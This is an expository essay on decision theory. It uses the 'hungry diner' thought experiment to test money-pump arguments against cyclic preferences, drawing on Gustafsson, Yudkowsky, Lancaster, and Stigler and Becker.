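# Resolving Preference Cycles by Looking for the Good Underneath: The Hungry Diner and the Limits of the Move

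## The hungry diner and the argument against preference cycles

A preference cycle is a set of preferences that leads back to its start, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Decision theorists have long tended to regard such cycles as irrational. Their best-known argument is that a trader could charge anyone with such preferences for a series of swaps that leaves him with what he had at the beginning. The hungry diner is a proposed counterexample. He seems to have a preference cycle and pays to go round it, yet it is hard to say what he is doing wrong.

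The case comes from an online forum discussion about whether rational agents need utility functions. A hungry man pays for a very good meal, eats it and feels full. Someone then offers, for a fee, to make him instantly hungry again (call this the reset), and he gladly pays because he wants to enjoy another good meal. Paying for dinner suggests that he prefers being full to being hungry, and paying for the reset suggests the opposite. The forum writer who proposed the case granted that this is exploitation on paper, but denied that anything is wrong with it from the diner's own point of view, since the reset is a service the diner is happy to have.

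### Preferences and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person ranks one thing above another. Philosophers write "X ≻ Y" when a person strictly prefers X to Y, and they distinguish this from indifference, where the person ranks the two equally. Nearly everyone accepts that if X ≻ Y, then it is not the case that Y ≻ X. Transitivity further requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

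A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The word "utility" misleads many newcomers because economists once used it to mean pleasure itself, and explained choices by how much pleasure each option would yield. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough for this, and that social scientists should make do with rankings. In modern usage, the ranking comes first and the numbers represent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, makes the same point in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for the website Arbital. He notes that multiplying every number in a utility function by 9.2 produces, for all practical purposes, the same function, because it fits the same behavior.

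So a utility function over "hungry" and "full" has very little work to do. It needs two numbers, in the right order. The diner's payments require:

- u(full) > u(hungry), because he pays for the meal;
- u(hungry) > u(full), because he pays for the reset.

No two numbers satisfy both lines.

The diner's cycle has only two members, which makes it worse than the three-member cycles common in the literature, because he breaks the one-way rule within a single pair. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A respects that rule in every pair, and the problem appears only when we combine the three pairs. The diner also breaks transitivity, because full ≻ hungry and hungry ≻ full would together imply full ≻ full, and nothing is strictly better than itself.

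This is a reason to doubt the description. Philosophers usually take the one-way rule to be part of what "prefers" means, so a report that someone strictly prefers full to hungry and hungry to full, at one time and in the same sense, is nearly unintelligible. Donald Davidson held a similar view about transitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring length meant, so we should try to interpret the phrase in a way that makes it transitive. The same goes for "preferred to". Anyone who follows Davidson will look for another account of what the diner wants before calling him irrational.

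The room for another account depends on what we think preferences are. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining them by choices alone, without reference to the mind. On that definition, once we have described the diner's two purchases as choices between being hungry and being full, there is nothing more to find out. Most economists did not go this far. If preferences are mental evaluations that explain choices, we can still ask what the diner was paying for.

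That question calls for a distinction between two ways of valuing something. A thing has terminal value for a person if he values it for its own sake, and instrumental value if he values it only for what it leads to. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks, to take an example from the encyclopedia, depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. She does not care about the wood as such. The diner's hunger looks similar, since he buys it in order to enjoy the next dinner, and if the kitchen had closed for the night he would presumably turn the reset down. One reply to the case builds on this: he values neither state for itself, only the good feeling or the nourishment that the exchange produces. (The writer who proposed the case thinks that moving the utility function off states only passes the problem on.)

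### The money pump

Failing to fit a utility function is not obviously a fault. A person might answer that his tastes are his own and don't have to fit a mathematical model. Yudkowsky takes this answer seriously, and he uses his pizza example to try to find something wrong with cyclic preferences that doesn't depend on valuing mathematical tidiness.

A customer says he prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He is about to get a mushroom slice when the offers begin.

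| Offer | Why he accepts | Slice he now has coming | Paid so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | Mushroom | Nothing |
| Pineapple instead of mushroom, for a penny | Prefers pineapple to mushrooms | Pineapple | One penny |
| Onion instead of pineapple, free | Prefers onions to pineapple | Onion | One penny |
| Mushroom instead of onion, free | Prefers mushrooms to onions | Mushroom | One penny |

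The customer ends with the slice he started with and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this "qualitatively bad behavior", and that verdict does not depend on which topping is nicest. The customer could have avoided paying to go in a circle by ranking the three toppings in any consistent order, or by declining to trade.

A series of trades like this is called a money pump. The agent prefers to accept each trade, but together the trades return him to his starting point with less money. One penny is enough for the argument, but the trader can charge for every swap. In the encyclopedia's version, a stamp collector pays ten cents each time she exchanges one stamp for another, and she has lost thirty cents by the time she gets her first stamp back. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the oldest version, from 1955, in which a dean has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship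 at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the assistant post to the full one because the salary is much higher. He prefers the associate post to the assistant one because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full post to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 a swap. After three swaps the candidate has paid $60 and has his original contract back, and the dean can repeat the trades.

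The forum posts on the diner call his situation a Dutch book. Strictly, a Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. The diner isn't betting, so "money pump" is the better name.

The stamp collector's trades also show exactly where the contradiction comes from. Write ⟨A, 0⟩ for owning stamp A having paid nothing, ⟨C, 10⟩ for owning stamp C having paid ten cents, and so on. Her choices reveal that

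⟨C, 10⟩ ≻ ⟨A, 0⟩, then ⟨B, 20⟩ ≻ ⟨C, 10⟩, then ⟨A, 30⟩ ≻ ⟨B, 20⟩.

This list alone contains no cycle. She prefers each entry to the one before, so we could number them 1, 2, 3, 4 and have a valid utility function. By transitivity, that function ranks ⟨A, 30⟩ above ⟨A, 0⟩, which means she would rather have stamp A and thirty cents less than have stamp A and keep the thirty cents. There is a cycle only when we add that she likes money and that stamp A is worth as much to her at the end as at the beginning, because she then also prefers ⟨A, 0⟩ to ⟨A, 30⟩.

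The same notation describes the diner, with dinner at $30 and a reset at $10 (the prices are arbitrary). He prefers ⟨full, 30⟩ to ⟨hungry, 0⟩, and ⟨hungry, 40⟩ to ⟨full, 30⟩. Transitivity then implies that he prefers being hungry and $40 poorer to being hungry and keeping the $40. This sounds as foolish as the stamp example, but most people who eat out are also hungry and poorer by the next day, because digestion makes them hungry again at no charge. They don't conclude that they should have stayed at home.

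### Does it help to see the trades coming?

A customer who knows all the offers in advance can avoid the simple version of the pump. Gustafsson shows this by backward induction, which means predicting the last choice first and working back to the present. The customer knows that if he takes the onion slice, he will then accept the free swap to mushrooms. Taking the onion slice would therefore leave him with mushrooms, and he prefers pineapple to mushrooms. So he pays his penny for the pineapple slice, refuses all later offers, and ends up with a topping he prefers at a price he was willing to pay.

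This protects him only from that particular series of offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, looked for a pump that works on people who plan, and *Money-Pump Arguments* contains one in which the payment comes first. Suppose the customer has an onion slice coming. He can pay a penny now to keep it and get no more offers. If he declines, the trader will offer him pineapple instead, and if he declines that too, the trader will offer him mushrooms. The customer reasons backward from the last offer. He would take mushrooms over onions, so turning down the pineapple means getting mushrooms, and he would rather have the pineapple. Turning down the first offer therefore means getting pineapple. He prefers onions to pineapple by more than a penny, so he pays. He has now paid for a slice he could have kept for nothing by refusing all three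 offers, and since he predicted everything correctly, the fault has to lie in his preferences.

Foresight has no such effect on the diner, because nothing he learns by looking ahead puts him off. If we tell him at the start of the evening that he will have dinner, a reset and a second dinner, and show him the full bill, he books a table. The pizza customer would have no reason to accept his own round trip if we offered it as a package, since he would be paying a penny to have a mushroom slice now and the same slice in a minute.

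### What the pump requires

EJT, who writes about money-pump arguments on the forum LessWrong, stresses that their conclusions depend on substantive assumptions and are not theorems. These assumptions might be false in a given case, and three of them matter for the diner.

The agent must value money, or whatever else he gives up. Gustafsson says that giving money away is not irrational if you do not prefer having more of it. The loss need not be money. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* notes that the time and effort of changing slices would also count. The diner meets this condition, since he would be pleased to get his reset for less.

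His preferences must also stay the same throughout. The pizza customer announces all three of his at once and keeps them through every trade, and Gustafsson's agents never revise theirs partway through. The LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* gives a related condition, that past trades must not influence what the agent wants now. The diner much less clearly qualifies. He wants to be full at seven o'clock and hungry at nine, and he may never want both at once. Or he may have had one steady preference all evening, for eating well, which he satisfies by buying different things before and after dinner. If either account is right, the two lines about u(hungry) and u(full) do not describe a ranking that he holds at any one time.

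The argument depends most on the condition that the agent finishes where he began. What counts as the same place depends on what he cares about, because Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. For the pizza customer, that is the topping on his slice and the money in his pocket. The description can leave out that he was briefly going to have pineapple, because he doesn't care about that. When he gets the mushroom slice back, everything he cares about is as it was, except that he has a penny less.

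"Hungry" is not a final outcome in this sense, at least for this diner, because it describes his stomach at one moment and leaves out whether he has just enjoyed the superb dinner he went out and paid for. His bodily state is the same when he is hungry at seven before dinner and hungry at nine after it, but he cares a great deal about whether he has had the dinner.

The seller's character does not explain the difference between the two cases, even if the pizza customer is dealing with a swindler and the diner with someone who means him well. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty describes an ice-cream seller who only wants people to get the flavor they like, and who lets his patrons decide how small a fee to pay. Jones, a patron with cyclic preferences, still trades her way to being worse off financially and "better off in no respect".

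Dougherty's phrase fits the usual test for a self-defeating strategy. In EJT's definition, a strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in a respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Refusing every swap dominates what the pizza customer did, because he would have had the same slice and one more penny. Staying at home does not dominate what the diner did, because he would have had more money but missed a dinner that he wanted and was willing to pay for.

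## One level deeper: valuing what the exchange produces

A commenter on the original forum post replied that the diner values neither hunger nor fullness for itself, and that we don't value going from hungry to full as an end either. We value it because it makes us feel good (and supplies nutrients). So the utility function should include the good feeling and leave out hunger and fullness. I will call this the one-level-deeper move, and I will call what the diner is after the underlying good. For now I will take that good to be the feeling, although a diner who eats mainly for nourishment would need a different calculation.

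The commenter added that the diner's strategy is coherent only if he could not have bought the same amount of good feeling for less. Without this condition, which we can call the price test, many foolish purchases would count as coherent because they give the buyer some good feeling.

### The procedure

The comment is only a few sentences long and doesn't set out a method, but we can turn it into one that applies to any apparent preference cycle:

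1. List the exchanges, with what the agent gives up and receives in each.
2. Ask what he wants each exchange for, and keep asking until the answer is something he wants for its own sake.
3. Define his utility function over that underlying good and over money, leaving out the states he exchanged.
4. Recompute each exchange as a purchase of the underlying good, and check that the good is worth more to him than he pays for it.
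5. Apply the price test, by checking whether he knew of a cheaper way to get the same amount.

Most of the difficulty is in step 2. The rest is arithmetic.

### Why his preferences seem to reverse

A person with one fixed goal can want opposite things an hour apart. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives an example. Someone who wants chocolate puts his car keys in his pocket, because he needs them to open the car, which he needs to reach the supermarket. Then he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, and he takes the keys out again, though he likes chocolate as much as before.

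Yudkowsky then builds a simple model of a decision-maker from four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function over the outcomes, and a conditional probability function that gives the chance of each outcome under each action. Suppose that your sister has pneumonia. The outcome in which she lives gets utility 1 and the outcome in which she dies gets 0. She has a 90% chance of living if you give her penicillin and a 30% chance if you don't. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over the outcomes:

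- giving penicillin: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9;
- not giving it: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

So you give her the penicillin. Penicillin does not appear in your utility function, and its instrumental value comes entirely from the probabilities. If you came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, you would try just as hard to keep it away from her, and your utility function would not change.

We can describe the diner in the same way. His utility function covers pleasure and money and stays fixed all evening, but the results of his actions change. At seven, ordering dinner gives him pleasure. At nine, it would give him very little because he is full, but paying for the reset and then ordering dinner would give him pleasure again. He picks the better action each time, and ordering dinner happens to leave him full while the reset happens to leave him hungry.

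This doesn't mean the diner values fullness for its own sake. Yudkowsky warns that people who discuss values in the abstract start to treat instrumental values as if they mattered independently of their consequences. Opening a car door is usually a good way to get into a car, but nobody stands around all day opening car doors, and nobody would get in by ripping the door off with a steam shovel. Instrumental value is a shortcut that saves us from working out the consequences each time, and we have to drop it when the usual consequences don't follow.

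"He prefers full to hungry" is a shortcut of this kind. It describes a hungry man in a restaurant well enough, because he normally becomes full by eating something he enjoys. But suppose someone offers him an injection that makes him full at once, with no meal and no pleasure. If he is after the pleasure, he should refuse the injection even if it is free, since he would lose his appetite and get nothing in return. He preferred having dinner to going without, and fullness came with the dinner.

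### The evening in dollars

Suppose a meal costs $20 and gives the diner pleasure he would pay up to $50 for. The reset costs $10, and dinner after a reset is as enjoyable as the first one.

| Purchase | Price | Value of pleasure | Total gain so far | He is now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First dinner | $20 | $50 | $30 | Full |
| Reset | $10 | $0 | $20 | Hungry |
| Second dinner | $20 | $50 | $50 | Full |
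| Reset | $10 | $0 | $40 | Hungry |

After each round of dinner and reset, the diner is hungry again and has $30 less. The money pump argument is based only on this outcome, but he has also had $50 worth of pleasure, so each round gains him $20.

The reset's row, taken alone, shows a loss. He buys the reset because it makes another dinner possible. That dinner will bring him $30 more than it costs, so he should pay up to $30 for the reset, or nothing if the kitchen has closed. The final reset in the table therefore wastes $10 unless he means to eat a third dinner.

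If the diner can have one more dinner, starting hungry is worth $30 to him ($50 of pleasure minus the $20 bill). Starting full is worth $20, because he has to buy the $10 reset first. So we were wrong to infer from his first purchase that u(full) > u(hungry). He gave up the better starting point when he ate, and was glad to, because he got $50 of pleasure for it.

Now take the pizza customer through the same steps, and let the trader charge a penny for every swap. The customer wants each swap for the sake of the slice he will eventually eat, so the underlying good is the pleasure of eating it. Write m, p and o for the pleasure, in cents, that he would get from mushroom, pineapple and onion. For all three swaps to be worth a penny, we need:

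- p − m > 1;
- o − p > 1;
- m − o > 1.

If we add these up, every letter on the left appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the left side totals 0, while the right side totals 3. Since 0 is not greater than 3, no values he could place on the toppings satisfy them all. He eats nothing between swaps, so a round brings him no pleasure and costs him three cents.

The diner avoids this because he eats during the round. The reset removes his fullness but not the enjoyment he has already had from the dinner, so his gains do not cancel.

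Another commenter on the same post pointed out that if the pizza customer enjoys paying to switch slices, he does get something for his three cents. That could be true of somebody, but we need a reason to believe it other than the fact that he keeps paying. Otherwise we could excuse any behavior this way.

### Applying the price test

So far the diner could get hungry again only by paying for the reset. Suppose he learns that a brisk walk would restore his appetite just as well. He would pay $4 to avoid the effort, so a round with the walk costs him $24 and leaves him $26 better off, while a round with the paid reset costs $30 and leaves him $20 better off. If he still pays for the reset, he fails the price test by $6.

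He still comes out $20 ahead, so nobody has pumped him the way the trader pumps the pizza customer. But paying for the reset is now a dominated strategy in EJT's sense, because walking gives him the same pleasure at a lower cost. The price test therefore reveals a kind of waste that we would miss if we checked only whether the agent goes in a circle and loses.

If the walk takes an hour that he would rather spend talking to his friends, we have to add the value of that hour to the $4. If it is raining, we have to add the discomfort of walking in the rain. Once the total passes $10, he is right to pay for the reset. The alternative must also supply the same amount of the good, so he doesn't fail the test by ignoring a cheap snack that he would barely enjoy.

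A purchase can pass the price test and still not be sensible, which is why the procedure has a separate step 4. Suppose the diner can't take the walk and the only reset available costs $35. He has no cheaper way to get the pleasure of another dinner, so the purchase passes the price test. But the reset and dinner together would cost him $55 and the pleasure is worth $50, so he should go home.

Taken literally, the commenter's wording of the test would make the diner incoherent if a cheaper method existed that he had never heard of. That seems too harsh. On Yudkowsky's account, instrumental values depend on what the agent believes, so a man who has never noticed that walking makes him hungry is missing a fact about walking, and his preferences may still be coherent. Step 5 therefore covers only the alternatives he knew about.

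### A pill that gives the same feeling

The walk changes how the diner gets hungry, but he still eats dinner. A more radical offer is a $5 pill that gives him exactly the feeling another dinner would have given him. He can have the pill or the dinner, but not both.

| Way to get the feeling | Cost | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid reset and dinner | $30 | $20 |
| Walk and dinner | $24 | $26 |
| Pill | $5 | $45 |

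If the feeling is all he values, he should take the pill. Yudkowsky makes the general point that someone whose utility function covers only his own states of mind would be indifferent between any two futures in which his state of mind was the same. Such a diner has no reason to prefer the restaurant, so he should choose by price.

I suspect many people who enjoy eating out would refuse. Suppose the diner believes the pill works and still chooses the reset and dinner. He is paying $25 more for the same feeling, so the dinner must give him something else worth at least $25 to him. Perhaps he wants the company or the nourishment, or to have actually eaten the meal. Whatever it is, we left it out at step 2.

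Imaginary cases like this one are a standard way to separate means from ends. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, observes that people can mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one when the two reliably go together. To find out whether someone values biodiversity for its own sake, we can ask about a rare rodent species whose survival affects nothing else. Dinner and the good feeling ordinarily go together, and the pill separates them. The diner might still want the dinner both for its own sake and for the feeling. *Intrinsic values*, a short teaching text from the University of Hong Kong, gives the similar example of someone who wants to own a dog and also wants the dog as a companion.

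Someone determined to defend the feeling as the only good might reply that the diner refused the pill because refusing felt right. Yudkowsky discusses a philosopher who argues in a similar way that we care only about our own states of mind, so a mother looks after her son because believing he is well makes her happy. If you object that a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, which would not make her happy, the philosopher answers that she must have done it because of the feeling of importance she attached to the decision.

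Yudkowsky objects that the philosopher has switched from utility to expected utility. Utility applies to outcomes, while expected utility applies to actions. The original claim was that the mother ranks outcomes by how she will feel in them. Saying that saving her son seemed the most important thing to do means only that this action ranked highest, which would be true whatever outcome she was aiming at.

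The same confusion can arise about the pill. If "refusing felt right" means that the diner wanted another feeling, such as pride, we can add that feeling to the pill's effects and offer it again. If he still refuses, he cares about something other than how he feels. If the phrase means only that he preferred to refuse, it doesn't explain why.

None of this brings the preference cycle back. We return to step 2, add whatever else the diner values about dinner, and recalculate. The pill no longer counts against him, because it doesn't supply everything that the dinner does. The walk still counts against him, because a dinner after a walk has the same food and company as a dinner after a paid reset, so adding those things to his utility function doesn't justify the extra $6.

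### Lancaster's characteristics

Economists developed a general theory of this kind decades before the forum discussion. In traditional consumer theory, each good enters the utility function separately. Lancaster (1966), in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, objected that this makes butter and margarine no more closely related than shoes and boats. He proposed that consumers care about the characteristics of goods. *Lancaster's (1966) Characteristics Model*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, gives the example of a half gallon of orange juice, which the consumer wants for characteristics such as its vitamin C, potassium, and sweet and tart taste.

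The model has a simple mathematical form. Let x be the list of quantities of each good that a person buys, and let z be the list of quantities of each characteristic that he gets. Then

z = Bx,

where B is a table that gives the amount of each characteristic in one unit of each good. The consumer pays for x but has preferences over z. In the diner's case, the surface preferences concern x and the underlying good is z.

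The price test has a counterpart based on counting goods. Lancaster (1975) explains in *The Theory of Household Behavior* that if a set of goods has only R different characteristics between them, an efficient consumer never needs to buy more than R different goods. Someone who cares only about vitamin C can buy whichever product has the most per dollar and ignore the others. If he also cares about potassium, two products will be enough. Lancaster points out that nobody can observe this efficiency in the traditional theory, where each good matters in its own way, but in his theory we can look for it by counting the goods a consumer buys.

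If the good feeling is the only characteristic the diner cares about, he needs only one source of it, the pill. So if he knowingly buys pills on some nights and dinners on others while prices stay the same, he is either wasting money or wants something besides the good feeling.

Lancaster's rule assumes that characteristics add up, so two cartons of orange juice contain twice the vitamin C of one. This assumption fits dinner less well, because eating a second dinner on a full stomach doesn't double the pleasure. We can get round this by counting "dinner while hungry" as a single good, including the price of the reset when the diner needs one, but the model doesn't explain how hunger works.

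His 1975 paper also shows how the price test can mislead when applied to real purchases. He describes a household of two people who choose among six goods with two characteristics. Each person efficiently buys two goods, but they choose different ones, so the household buys four. A single person who wanted the same total of each characteristic would have bought only two. An observer with only the household's receipts might conclude that someone was being wasteful, when the two people wanted different things.

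### Stable tastes and the music lover

A later version of the theory leaves more room for hunger, because it covers the consumer's own condition as well as what he buys. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, treat a household as something like a small factory. It buys goods in the market and combines them with time, skill and other inputs to make what they call commodities, and its utility function covers only the commodities. In simplified form,

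U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), with each Z = f(X, t, S, Y),

where X stands for goods bought in the market, t for time, S for skills and other human capital, and Y for everything else. Nobody buys or sells a commodity directly, so it has no market price. It has a "shadow price", which is what it costs the household to produce a little more of it.

Stigler and Becker used this to defend the very strong claim that economists can usefully treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. When behavior changes, they look for a change in prices, including shadow prices, or in incomes. Callahan (2001), in an article also titled *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, calls this a startling view of tastes. If he liked chocolate ice cream last year and vanilla this year, he would ordinarily say that his tastes had changed.

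Their treatment of music is a good example. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Marshall set this aside as a case of changing taste. Stigler and Becker explain it with an unchanging utility function U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation a person produces and Z is everything else. Appreciation depends on the time he spends listening and on his "music capital", the training and experience that help him enjoy what he hears. His music capital depends in turn on his education and on how much music he has appreciated in the past.

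So listening today makes later listening more productive. On their account, the shadow price of appreciation is his wage divided by the appreciation an extra hour would produce, minus the value of the time today's listening will save him later. As he gains experience, an hour produces more appreciation, so the shadow price tends to fall. He then consumes more appreciation for the same reason he would buy more of any good whose price fell.

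His listening time need not increase as he gains experience. Suppose that an hour of his time is worth $20, ignoring the savings from future listening. As a beginner he listens for two hours a week and gets one unit of appreciation from each hour, so a unit costs $20. With experience he gets four units from an hour, and the price falls to $5. He then needs only an hour and a half a week if he wants six units, but three hours if he wants twelve. His listening time rises only if his demand for appreciation responds strongly enough to the fall in its price, a result that Stigler and Becker expected to surprise many readers. They also predict that people will spend extra time on music when young, as an investment, and that music capital may decline in old age, when fewer years remain to benefit from it.

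They do not discuss hunger, but we can treat it as one of the inputs to the pleasure of eating. The diner arrives with plenty of hunger, so $20 buys him pleasure worth $50. Dinner uses up that hunger. Afterward the same pleasure costs him $30, because he has to buy hunger as well as food, and without the reset or some substitute he can't buy the pleasure at any price. His taste for the pleasure of eating hasn't changed, but the pleasure's shadow price has risen.

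Eating has the opposite effect from listening to music, because it makes the next meal harder to enjoy. Stigler and Becker describe a similar effect with heroin. In their account, the user produces a commodity called euphoria, and each use reduces his capacity to produce it later. The diner's capacity, however, recovers by itself before the next day's dinner.

### Nobody observes the commodity

The main objection to this theory is that we never observe the commodities. We can count the hours a person spends at concerts, but we can't measure music appreciation, so we can't check whether an hour produces more of it than before. If he starts going to more concerts, a believer in stable tastes can infer that the shadow price of music appreciation has fallen. Someone else can explain the same increase by saying that he has come to like music more.

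Stigler and Becker come close to admitting this. They note that one could also say that music capital raises the marginal utility of time spent on music. That means the more music he has heard, the more he values another hour of it, which is very close to what Marshall said. In their conclusion they write that they have "partly translated" unstable tastes into variables in the household's production functions. When they submitted the paper, the journal's editor complained that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to produce hypotheses that anyone could refute, even in principle.

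They have a reasonable but partial answer. They concede that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and they ask readers to judge it by whether it yields better predictions than talk of changing tastes. Some of their predictions are about things we can measure. For example, they expect a tax to affect addicts' consumption less if the addiction is harmful, like heroin, than if it is beneficial, like music. Evidence on taxes and consumption could count against that prediction, even though nobody has measured euphoria.

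The diner's $50 is open to the same objection. We made the figure up, and his purchases alone would not have revealed it. If he pays $10 for the reset and $20 for another dinner, we learn that he expects the two together to give him something worth at least $30, but not whether that something is pleasure.

To find that out, we have to change his circumstances and see what he does. If he is buying a good feeling, he should turn down the reset when the kitchen is closed, refuse the injection that makes him full without a meal, switch to the walk when he finds out about it, and take the pill. He might do the opposite in any of these cases. If he kept buying resets at midnight, with nothing left to eat and no plan to eat later, we would have good reason to stop explaining his purchases by the pleasure of dinner.

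## States, changes and histories: what a preference can range over

We can also deny that the diner has a preference cycle without asking what he gets out of dinner. He wants to be full at one time and hungry at another, and those wants don't conflict.

People have made the same point about places. In an example apparently from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. *Consistencies as meta-preferences*, a post on the Alignment Forum, replies that the rides make sense for someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. Its author also sees no inconsistency in wanting to eat when hungry but not after lunch.

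Suppose the diner eats at seven and buys the reset at nine. Once we add the times, his payments require:

- u(full at eight) > u(hungry at eight);
- u(hungry at nine) > u(full at nine).

There are now four outcomes instead of two. If we assign 1 to each outcome he pays for and 0 to the others, both lines are true.

Unlike the one-level-deeper move, this reply doesn't require us to know what the diner enjoys. But it also explains less, because a list of what he wants at each hour doesn't explain why he would turn down the reset when the kitchen is closed. The pizza customer could also try the same excuse, by claiming that he wanted pineapple at 7:00, onions at 7:01 and mushrooms at 7:02. We need some way to tell whether a person's wants really belong to different times.

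### Shirts and vouchers

A commenter on *a confusion about preference orderings* gave the example of someone who likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and who pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. He spends about $104 a year and keeps coming back to the same shirt, but this isn't a money pump, because he is paying to wear the color he likes on each day.

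Suppose that for next Monday he still prefers red to green, but also prefers yellow to red and green to yellow. He holds a ticket for a red shirt on Monday. He swaps it for a yellow ticket, swaps that for a green ticket, and then pays $1 to swap the green ticket for a red one. He will wear the same red shirt on Monday, but he has lost a dollar. He can't explain this by saying that his tastes vary with the day, because every ticket was for the same Monday.

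We can test the diner in the same way. At noon, a trader offers him two vouchers for eight tonight, when he has a dinner reservation. One will make him hungry at eight and the other will make him full. The diner holds the "full" voucher and pays $10 to change it for the "hungry" one. The trader then offers to change it back for another $10. The diner should refuse, because he still has the reservation and still wants an appetite for it. If he accepted, that would be a real preference cycle, because he would have paid $20 to get back the voucher he started with, without having eaten anything.

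The trader has to make both offers before the diner learns anything new. If the restaurant calls at one o'clock to cancel, the diner may well pay to be full at eight, for the same reason the man who wanted chocolate took his car keys back out of his pocket. The vouchers must also be for the same time, since a person can sensibly want to be full at three and hungry at eight.

The pizza customer fails the test. All his swaps concern one slice, which he will eat in a few minutes, so he doesn't eat pineapple at 7:00 or onions at 7:01. His excuse would work only if he cared which slice he was due to get at each minute, and hardly anyone cares about that.

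Philosophers disagree about whether a person's wants at different times have to fit together. Thoma (2024) notes that many decision theorists accept "time-slice rationality", the view that all requirements of rationality apply at a single moment. On that view, what the diner wants at seven cannot conflict with what he wants at nine. Chrisoula Andreou, whose work Thoma discusses, holds that there are also requirements on a series of choices, and that a person should not end up in a worse "appraisal category" (roughly, a worse grade of outcome) than she could have reached. The diner also meets Andreou's requirement if two good dinners are worth more to him than he pays for them.

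A weaker demand on wants over time came up in the discussion of the original post about the diner, Eli Tyre's *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments*. Tyre suggested thinking of preferences as gradients. In any situation there are directions in which a person would like to move, and those directions can change as he moves. This allows cycles, and it allows someone to predict that he will want a thing later without wanting it now. A commenter liked the idea but added the condition that if you can predict you will want something later, you want it now. Someone who breaks this condition will usually want to change himself to remove the conflict.

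The diner satisfies the condition. He endorses his whole cycle while he is in it. At seven he expects to want his hunger back at nine, and he looks forward to that. Another comment in the thread describes serial monogamists, who feel that each step takes them toward something good but who, the commenter imagines, would at no point endorse the whole cycle.

### What a purchase reveals

We inferred the diner's preferences from his payments. Such inferences can be wrong even when someone's preferences contain no cycle, as nostalgebraist shows in *a confusion about preference orderings*. Suppose you are in state A, and you like C best, then A, then B. You can't get from A to C directly, but you can get there through B, so you should go to B even though you prefer A to B. An observer who saw only the first step might wrongly conclude that you prefer B to A.

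"The diner prefers hungry to full" could mean two things. One is that he would choose to be hungry if nothing else were going to happen afterward. In that sense he has no preference cycle, because he would decline the reset if it were the last event of his evening.

By "prefer" we might also mean that the diner would choose to be hungry given everything he can do next. In this sense he prefers hungry to full at nine and full to hungry at seven, but this describes only his plan, and the preference changes as soon as the kitchen closes. Nostalgebraist objects to using the word this way because, each time you thought of a plan with several steps, we would have to say that you now prefer the result of every step to the result of the step before. That would mix up instrumental and terminal values.

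The $30 and $20 we assigned to starting hungry and starting full fit the second meaning, because they depend on his having another dinner. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, separate the two meanings mathematically. They use a reward function for what would be good to have and a value function for how good a position is once planning is taken into account.

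### Going round in your head

A commenter on Tyre's post thinks it is a mistake to define preferences by what someone would pay to move from one state to another. The usual money-pump stories seem to need a genie who can swap any reality for any other for a fee, and the commenter asks why we should worry about cycles if no such genie exists.

The commenter answers that preferences guide us while we are making up our minds. Suppose you start with option A as your default. You notice B, prefer it, and make it your new default. Then you notice C and switch to that. But you prefer A to C, so you switch back to A and begin again. Nobody has taken your money, but you are wasting time thinking. You would do better to treat A, B and C as equal and look for a D that you prefer to all three.

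Defining preferences this way also lets us compare things that nobody could offer you. For example, you may hope that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, is true. Even if we gave you a red button that made it true and a blue one that made it false, your choice might only show that you like red buttons. The commenter concedes that this definition requires us to suppose people can compare the desirability of abstract statements, and perhaps a mind doesn't need to work like that.

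Someone else in the thread suspected that people who get stuck usually want several things at once, and that the pizza customer could just buy three pizzas. The commenter replied that this kind of indecision is usually not a cycle. People learn how good a decision they can normally make, and stop thinking when they reach that standard. Occasionally no option is good enough, and then they keep searching for too long.

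The diner isn't stuck in either way. He wants to eat the food before he becomes hungry again, so he switches between hunger and fullness by eating, not by changing his mind. A man with a real cycle would stand outside the restaurant, deciding he would rather be full, then hungry, then full again, and would never go in.

In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014), Levy sets out and criticizes a similar argument that Gustafsson published in 2013. If the candidate chooses only once, from all three contracts together, there are no trades, so the dean can't exploit him. But whichever contract he picks, he prefers another, so no choice will satisfy him.

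Levy objects that this follows only if the candidate's preferences between pairs determine what he prefers when he has all three in front of him, and they may not. He could pick at random, or he could treat the choice among all three as a different situation and be content with one of them. Either way, his preferences between pairs would still form a cycle. Levy concludes that the single-choice version has not shown what is irrational about having cyclic preferences.

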